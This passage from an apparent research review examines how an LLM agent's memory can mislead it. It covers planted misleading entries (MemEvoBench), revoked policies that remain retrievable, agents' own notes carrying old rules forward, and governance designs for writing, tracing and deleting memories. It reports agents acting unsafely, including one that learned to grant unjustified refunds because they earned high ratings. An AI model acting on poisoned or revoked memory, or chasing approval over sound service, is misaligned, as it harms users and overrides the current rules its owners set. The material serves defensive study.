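The first test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with histories written by hand. Each case paired a record of past actions and the feedback on them with a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In one medical case, calm reassurance had been the successful action. When a user then reported a gunshot wound, the agent offered comfort and suggested deep breathing.

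The seven models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the histories. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. A warning to treat memories only as references lowered the average to 51.4%. These results show that models readily follow a misleading pattern in their memory. Because the researchers supplied the pattern, the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would build one up itself.

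In the second test, the researchers let the pattern develop while an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service. After every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with good ratings.

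The record of that refund was accurate, since the customer did give a high rating. The mistake was to treat the rating as a sign of good service, when it reflected only what the customer wanted. An auditor looking for a gradual decline would have seen nothing until the sudden change. But the evidence is too thin to treat round 60 as a general threshold, because each test request counts for ten percentage points and the logs contain only one turning point.

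### MemEvoBench: memories that mislead on purpose

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test in which the memory for each case mixes sound entries with deliberately misleading ones. It has 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 tasks that involve tools. Most of the misleading entries are largely accurate but leave out a warning or generalise too far, such as an entry that recommends a headache remedy without mentioning who should avoid it.

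Each case runs for three rounds of related requests, and the agent's replies go into its memory after each round. In some runs, a model plays a biased user who praises risky shortcuts and criticises caution. GPT-5.2 judges whether each reply shows the unsafe behaviour the case targets.

To see what memory contributed, Xie and colleagues ran some models without it. These are the shares of unsafe replies in the first round:

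| Model | Questions, no memory | Questions, with memory | Tool tasks, no memory | Tool tasks, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | Not tested | 74.7% |

Misleading memories caused many more unsafe replies to the questions. On the tool tasks, the two models tested with and without memory failed about as often in both conditions. With a more structured memory system called A-MEM, Qwen3-32B failed in 60.2% of the tool tasks, less often than without memory. The high failure rates on the tool tasks are therefore weak evidence that memory is dangerous.

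The tool tasks have the same problem as the Enron count. With no memory at all, Qwen3-32B's share of unsafe replies rose from 78.3% in the first round to 89.2% in the third, so the later tasks seem to have been harder to handle safely. Worsening memory may therefore not explain the average rise across all nine models, from 75.6% to 84.3%.

The effect of biased feedback is clearer, because the models faced the same questions with and without it. In the first round, before any feedback had reached the memory, the average was 76.2% in both conditions. By the third round it was 85.5% with biased feedback and 75.2% without. Storing praise for their flawed answers made the models steadily worse on these questions, while storing the answers alone did not. This fits the refund case, where a good rating came just before the change in behaviour.

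Self-editing can also make agents safer. Xie and colleagues gave the models a tool for correcting misleading memory entries and, for the questions, a web search to check them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe replies in the first round fell from 67% to 19%, below its 27.3% without memory. The search probably accounts for part of that drop. On the tool tasks, where the model could correct entries but not search, the unsafe share fell only from 74.7% to 54.2%. Most models became less accurate at spotting misleading entries in later rounds.

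### False entries, misplaced entries and sheer volume

These experiments involve different failures, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

A false or misleading entry is the easiest to look for, because someone can compare it with its source. The checker also has to notice what is missing, since an entry about a remedy may copy a sentence from its source word for word but omit the warning in the next one.

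An accurate memory entry can do harm in the wrong setting. An agent should keep a patient's record for when that patient writes, but should not have access to it when answering someone else. Keeping a separate store for each patient would prevent that leak, but it wouldn't help when the memory and the request belong to the same person. Guo, Guo and colleagues found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that harmless memories about a user can lead a model to treat that user's harmful request as legitimate.

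When the volume of memory causes the problem, there may be no bad entry to find. In the OpenClaw tests, the note about the health check caused no leaks without the added history, and the added history was harmless by itself. Deleting any one exchange would probably change little.

SE-Agent's strategies are harder to classify. Each one may have been good advice for fixing bugs, and the harm may have come from applying it to malicious requests or from a general push towards completing tasks.

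An owner can test for all of these failures without knowing their cause. If the memory is in a git repository, as Letta's is, the owner can restore a copy from each month, give every copy the same requests in an isolated environment, and run them once more with no memory. Discarding the copies afterwards keeps the test out of the agent's memory.

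## Rules for writing, tracing and revoking a memory

An owner who finds an outdated or harmful memory has to make sure agents stop using it. Many memory systems mark such an entry as revoked but keep it so that people can look up what the agent once relied on. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether the mark changes what an agent does.

They loaded memory systems with pairs of contradictory policies. In a typical pair, the old, revoked policy allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and the replacement prohibited it. An agent then received an ordinary question on the subject, along with the entries the memory system ranked most relevant, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Each condition had 810 trials, ten for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models.

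One of the systems, Graphiti, stores facts as a network and records when each fact was valid. It returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above the replacement. The agent received the text of both policies but not the label showing which one was revoked.

| Defence, tested on Graphiti | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2% |
| An instruction to ignore superseded facts | 38.4% |
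| A check on the action the agent chose | 19.0% |
| A filter that removes revoked entries before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the model couldn't identify which policy to ignore. The check on actions worked better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real deployment probably wouldn't have. The filter cut unsafe actions from 358 to none. Another system, mem0, hides expired entries by default and also had no unsafe actions. When the researchers changed only that setting, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 42.1%.

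These results depend on the mark being there, and in this test the researchers had set it themselves. In another test, they gave the systems plain text saying the policy had changed. Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in only four of the nine scenarios. Mem0 and two other systems, langmem and cognee, stored both policies and marked neither. Zep, which runs on Graphiti's engine, marked the old policy in six scenarios but doesn't show the mark to applications, so they can't filter on it.

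### When the agent's own notes carry the policy forward

Agents often record their decisions, and the record can outlast the policy behind it. Shen and colleagues selected the Graphiti runs in which the first agent acted unsafely and saved its decision to memory. Three later agents then handled related tasks, with or without the filter.

The researchers saved the decision in two ways. In the direct version, they wrote it into memory as an explicit entry. In the natural version, they passed it through Graphiti's usual processing, which can omit material or mark it as superseded. The percentages below are the shares of later agents that acted unsafely.

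| How the decision was saved | Filter | First later agent | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly (356 runs) | Off | 98.0% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Directly (356 runs) | On | 71.6% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Naturally (358 runs) | Off | 81.8% | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| Naturally (358 runs) | On | 7.5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

The filter removed the revoked policy but left the agent's note, which Graphiti treated as current. The natural version did much better because Graphiti kept only 22 of the 358 decisions as current entries. In 19 of the 22 runs where it kept one, the next agent acted unsafely despite the filter. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions is closer to the direct version.

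These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier zero, which covers all 810 trials, because the table leaves out every run in which the first agent acted safely. If those runs were included and had all stayed safe, the filtered rates for the first of the later agents would be about 31% with direct saving and 3% with natural saving.

The first agent also worked without the filter. In a separate test, three agents shared one memory and the filter covered every read from the start. None acted unsafely in 810 runs, so a filter can prevent bad notes as well as bad actions if it is in place early enough. But a filter can't hide a policy before anyone revokes it. Notes written while the policy was valid may have been correct at the time, and they remain in memory when it changes.

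### One policy and two derived notes

Suppose an engineering lead sets a rule for releasing software, and an agent acts on it. The entries and dates here are invented.

| Entry | Date | Text | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2 March | One reviewer is enough to approve a release. | The engineering lead |
| Note A | 9 April | Released the payments update with one reviewer's approval. | Policy 1 |
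| Note B | 20 May | Payments updates need one reviewer. | Note A |
| Policy 2 | 1 June | Every release needs two reviewers. | The engineering lead |

On 1 June the lead revokes Policy 1. A filter hides it, but an agent preparing a payments update can still find Note B. Deleting Policy 1 instead also leaves Note B findable, and it breaks the link in Note A. Deleting everything that cites Policy 1 removes Note A but misses Note B, which cites only Note A.

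The system has to follow every link down the chain. It can then withdraw Note B or rewrite it from Policy 2. Note A is an accurate record of a release, so an auditor may want to keep it, but agents should no longer treat it as guidance.

Comparing dates doesn't solve this. Shen and colleagues built a guard for memories without reliable marks. When two entries conflict, the guard withholds the older one. If the agent had written Note B on 5 June, after Policy 2, the guard could hide the real policy and keep the note. An early version made a similar mistake. When entries had no dates, it used their order in the search results to decide which was older, and in one case this hid the current policy and raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The guard now keeps both entries if it can't tell which is older, and reports the conflict.

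Research on skills also suggests that removing the source isn't enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent built new skills from harmful old ones. Removing the original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants recovered more, but not all of it. Zep Agent Skills already acts on the links between skills and their sources. If someone deletes a record that supports a skill, the system withdraws the skill from search until it can repair it.

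### How far a deletion should reach

A system can follow only the links it has recorded. Liu and Zhao found that the sources a model chooses to cite are often incomplete, so a system that relies on them will miss some links. A more cautious system records everything the model could see when it wrote an entry and treats all of it as a source.

LinEra, a system by Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, does this. It encrypts memories so that deleting a source also makes every recorded descendant unreadable. Lin and colleagues report what happened when LinEra deleted 1% of the turns in ten long conversations:

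| What the model saw when writing a memory | Derived memories erased | Score on later questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

When a model summarises a whole session, each memory has many possible sources, so deleting one remark can remove most of the memory. If the model writes from short passages instead, deletion removes far less. In this test, that approach also scored slightly better before anything was deleted, though the result comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

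### Seven checks on a single write

Note B causes trouble later, but a system could have stopped it on 20 May. Lin and colleagues propose Verifiable Memory Governance (VMG), a set of five requirements that covers who may write an entry, whether people can trace it, who may read it, and whether they can reverse or erase it. Ding and colleagues describe the information that each entry would need to carry, including its authority, scope and history. Together with SSGM, Lam and colleagues' proposal for governed memory, these suggest seven checks. Here they are applied to the agent's request to save "Payments updates need one reviewer":

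1. **Who is the source?** VMG requires software to authenticate the source of every entry. A label that the model writes itself doesn't count. The source here is the agent, drawing on its own log.
2. **Does the source have authority over this kind of entry?** Ding and colleagues separate evidence, preferences, policies, skills and commitments to act. An owner could let the agent record evidence but not set policy. The software would then reject Note B, and the agent could save "On 9 April, one reviewer approved the payments update" instead.
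3. **What evidence supports it?** VMG requires a trail back to the original events through every summary and merger. Note B's trail runs through Note A to Policy 1, which covered all releases and never mentioned payments.
4. **Where does it apply?** The entry needs a list of the people, tasks and tools that may use it. Note B might apply to the payments team but not to the team that runs the database.
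5. **When does it expire?** The lead could set a date or a condition, such as any change to Policy 1. The condition would have caught Note B on 1 June.
6. **Who may change it?** Ding and colleagues suggest labelling entries as freely revisable, replaceable only by a newer version, subject to decay, or locked. The agent might revise its own observations but never the lead's policies.
7. **How can someone undo it?** The system needs the earlier version, links to everything derived from the entry, and links to the actions it influenced. If the agent used Note B to release an update, someone has to find that release as well.

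Staged edits, as in SoMem, give the software a place to run these checks before an entry takes effect.

The second check helps most with Note B because it works even if the agent's evidence is accurate. One reviewer did approve the April update, but that approval doesn't give the agent authority to make a rule.

### How SSGM controls writing, reading and drift

Lam and colleagues place a layer of software between the agent and its memory. When the agent proposes an update ΔM, a gate G compares it with a protected set of core facts:

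Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ∪ G(ΔM, M_core)

The gate rejects an update only if it contradicts a core fact. It would have accepted Note B on 20 May, because Policy 2 didn't exist yet and the note contradicted nothing. The system would therefore have to recheck old entries whenever a core fact changes. The gate would also accept a false entry on any subject that the core facts don't cover.

A second gate controls reading. It checks the entry's source, whether the person or agent asking may see the entry, and whether the entry is fresh enough. Freshness follows a decay curve:

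w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here Δτ is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the entry, η sets how quickly freshness fades and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a cut-off of 0.1, an entry drops out after about 69 days without a successful retrieval.

Removing memories that have gone unused for a set period is a poor substitute for an expiry date. If agents consult an outdated release policy every day, each use restarts the period and the policy is never removed. A rule about the annual audit could disappear ten weeks after the last audit, long before anyone needs it again. Standing rules should therefore stay in force until someone with authority changes them.

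SSGM proposes correcting the memory against an unalterable log every N steps. This limits drift to about Nε, where ε is the most that one consolidation can add, plus any error that the correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.001, 500 uncorrected steps could add as much as 0.5 of drift, while correcting every 20 steps would keep the new drift to 0.02. The proof assumes that each correction leaves only a small, bounded error, which is hard to ensure in practice because a model may misread the log just as it misread the original events.

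### What researchers have tested

Neither framework has been tested as a whole, and the evidence concerns separate parts. SSGM is a conceptual design with hypotheses for other researchers to test. Lin and colleagues specify how to evaluate VMG but do not evaluate a system against it.

Some of the clearest evidence supports limiting who may read a memory entry. In the MemLeak experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, agents leaked information between simulated users who shared a memory store. Any one of three measures could block the leak: giving each user a separate part of the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking an entry's owner just before the agent read it.

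Lin and colleagues describe a rule by Louck that ties a memory entry's authority to its original source, so that summarising a web page can't turn it into a trusted instruction. Louck checked the rule in a limited mathematical model, which assumes that the software labels sources correctly. Shen and colleagues point out that such rules don't stop an agent from using a revoked policy, because the policy came from a legitimate source.

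Checks on whether evidence supports an entry are weaker. When Liu and Zhao tried using models to decide which entries to admit, the models let in most of the unsupported ones. Researchers have tested undoing changes mainly within the memory itself. ChronoMem, for instance, restores earlier snapshots but doesn't reverse arbitrary effects outside the memory, such as an email already sent.

Researchers have also paid little attention to what deserves an entry. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 200 dealt with writing to memory but only 68 with the earlier step of deciding which observations to keep. That is the lowest count for any stage leading up to an action, though even fewer works dealt with forgetting (66) and fewer still with rollback. Ding and colleagues explain that most systems apply a fixed extraction rule, chosen for how well it compresses or picks out striking details.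 Such a rule may preserve a useful sentence without recording who had the authority to say it.

### What training can add to code

A developer can also train a model to handle memory carefully. Anthropic uses *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, in training. Anthropic generally favours good judgment over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it says rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. It considers them most useful where errors would be severe, judgment may not be reliable enough, or flexibility would invite manipulation.

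Memory needs both rules enforced in code and norms learned in training. Suppose a developer trains a model to save a standing instruction only with a note of who approved it. The model might apply this norm to cases that no programmer foresaw, such as a line in a news article written to look like the user's preference. Code has trouble recognising such a line because that requires understanding what the article says and who is speaking.

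Training can't guarantee that the model follows the norm every time. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". A model that followed the norm on 99% of writes and made 30 writes a day would break it about twice a week. A file permission that stops the agent from changing policies would block every attempt, as long as the agent has no other way to change the file.

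A model trained to ignore revoked memories would still struggle if the prompt didn't show which memories were revoked. The prompts in Shen and colleagues' tests didn't show this, and none of their defences added a label to the text, although that would be easy to try.

Code has the opposite weakness, because it enforces only what someone thought to specify. When Shen and colleagues gave agents tools, the agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs. Adding a program meant to block dangerous commands didn't change that rate. The program refused a command in only nine of 360 runs, because the revoked policies encouraged actions that its rules didn't classify as dangerous. Filtering the memory lowered the rate to 2.2%.

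It makes sense to have code handle a memory's source, authority, scope and expiry, and to rely on the model's training for wording and relevance. The model then can't give itself a new permission by wording a note badly.

### Which writes need approval

Lam and colleagues concede that checking every write through their gates could make an agent too slow for live conversation. They suggest letting updates take effect at once and checking them in the background, but the agent could then act on a bad entry before the check finishes. That risk is tolerable for a note about someone's favourite restaurant but not for permission to move money.

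Another problem with human approval is that most people would probably stop reading the entries and just click "approve". An agent that writes 30 entries a day would ask its owner for almost 11,000 approvals a year. If one entry in 500 were harmful, the owner would see one about every 17 days, after hundreds of harmless ones.

It is better to ask for approval less often, only when a write would create or change a standing rule. If one write in a hundred does this, that means about two decisions a week. Code can check the other writes, and the owner can review a sample of them later.

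This works only if ordinary notes can't act as rules. In the write-back test, a record of one agent's decision was enough to mislead later agents. Software that controls actions should therefore check for a current policy and never accept a past decision as permission.

Having another agent handle the approvals may not help. Shen and colleagues had a second agent use the same memory to work out independently what the policy required. When the first agent had acted unsafely, the second also chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of cases. It still did so in 81.7% of cases without the first agent's note in memory, because both agents read the same revoked policy. A reviewing agent needs a separate, trusted copy of the current rules.

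Strict checks can also block legitimate changes. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who moves house and whose new address contradicts the one in memory. Checking the source's authority helps here too, because the system can accept the change from the user but hold it back if it comes from a web page.

### Keeping a history while honouring deletion

Full histories can conflict with a user's right to delete, especially when restoring an old snapshot brings deleted material back. Lin and colleagues address this in VMG's rule for rollback:

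L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(M_t₀))

L is the part of the memory that agents can use, t₀ is the earlier time to return to, and Pₜ applies today's deletions and access rules. Suppose a user deletes a medical note on 10 June, and on 20 June the owner restores the memory from 1 June. The restored version must leave out the note, even though the memory contained it on 1 June.

The audit log can keep the links between entries without keeping the deleted text. An auditor could then still see that Note B came from Note A, and when someone deleted Note A. These links can also be sensitive, for example if they show that a deleted entry led to a clinic appointment, so VMG applies the deletion policy to the log too.

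Lin and colleagues also want systems to show that a deletion worked. VMG requires the tester to set a limit ε in advance on how often test questions may still expose the deleted information. The tester must also show that the information was retrievable before the deletion, since a question that never exposed it can't show that the deletion worked. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if 300 independent test questions expose nothing, the true exposure rate for questions of that kind is probably below about 1%, though a different kind of question could still expose the information.

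An agent with an empty memory would pass any deletion test, so VMG adds a test of usefulness. The agent must reach a minimum score on tasks that need memory, and that minimum must be higher than its score with memory switched off.

This doesn't remove the conflict between keeping histories and deleting data. If a user deletes the only conversation that supports an entry, an auditor can no longer check whether the entry was accurate. The system then has to withdraw the entry or find other evidence for it.
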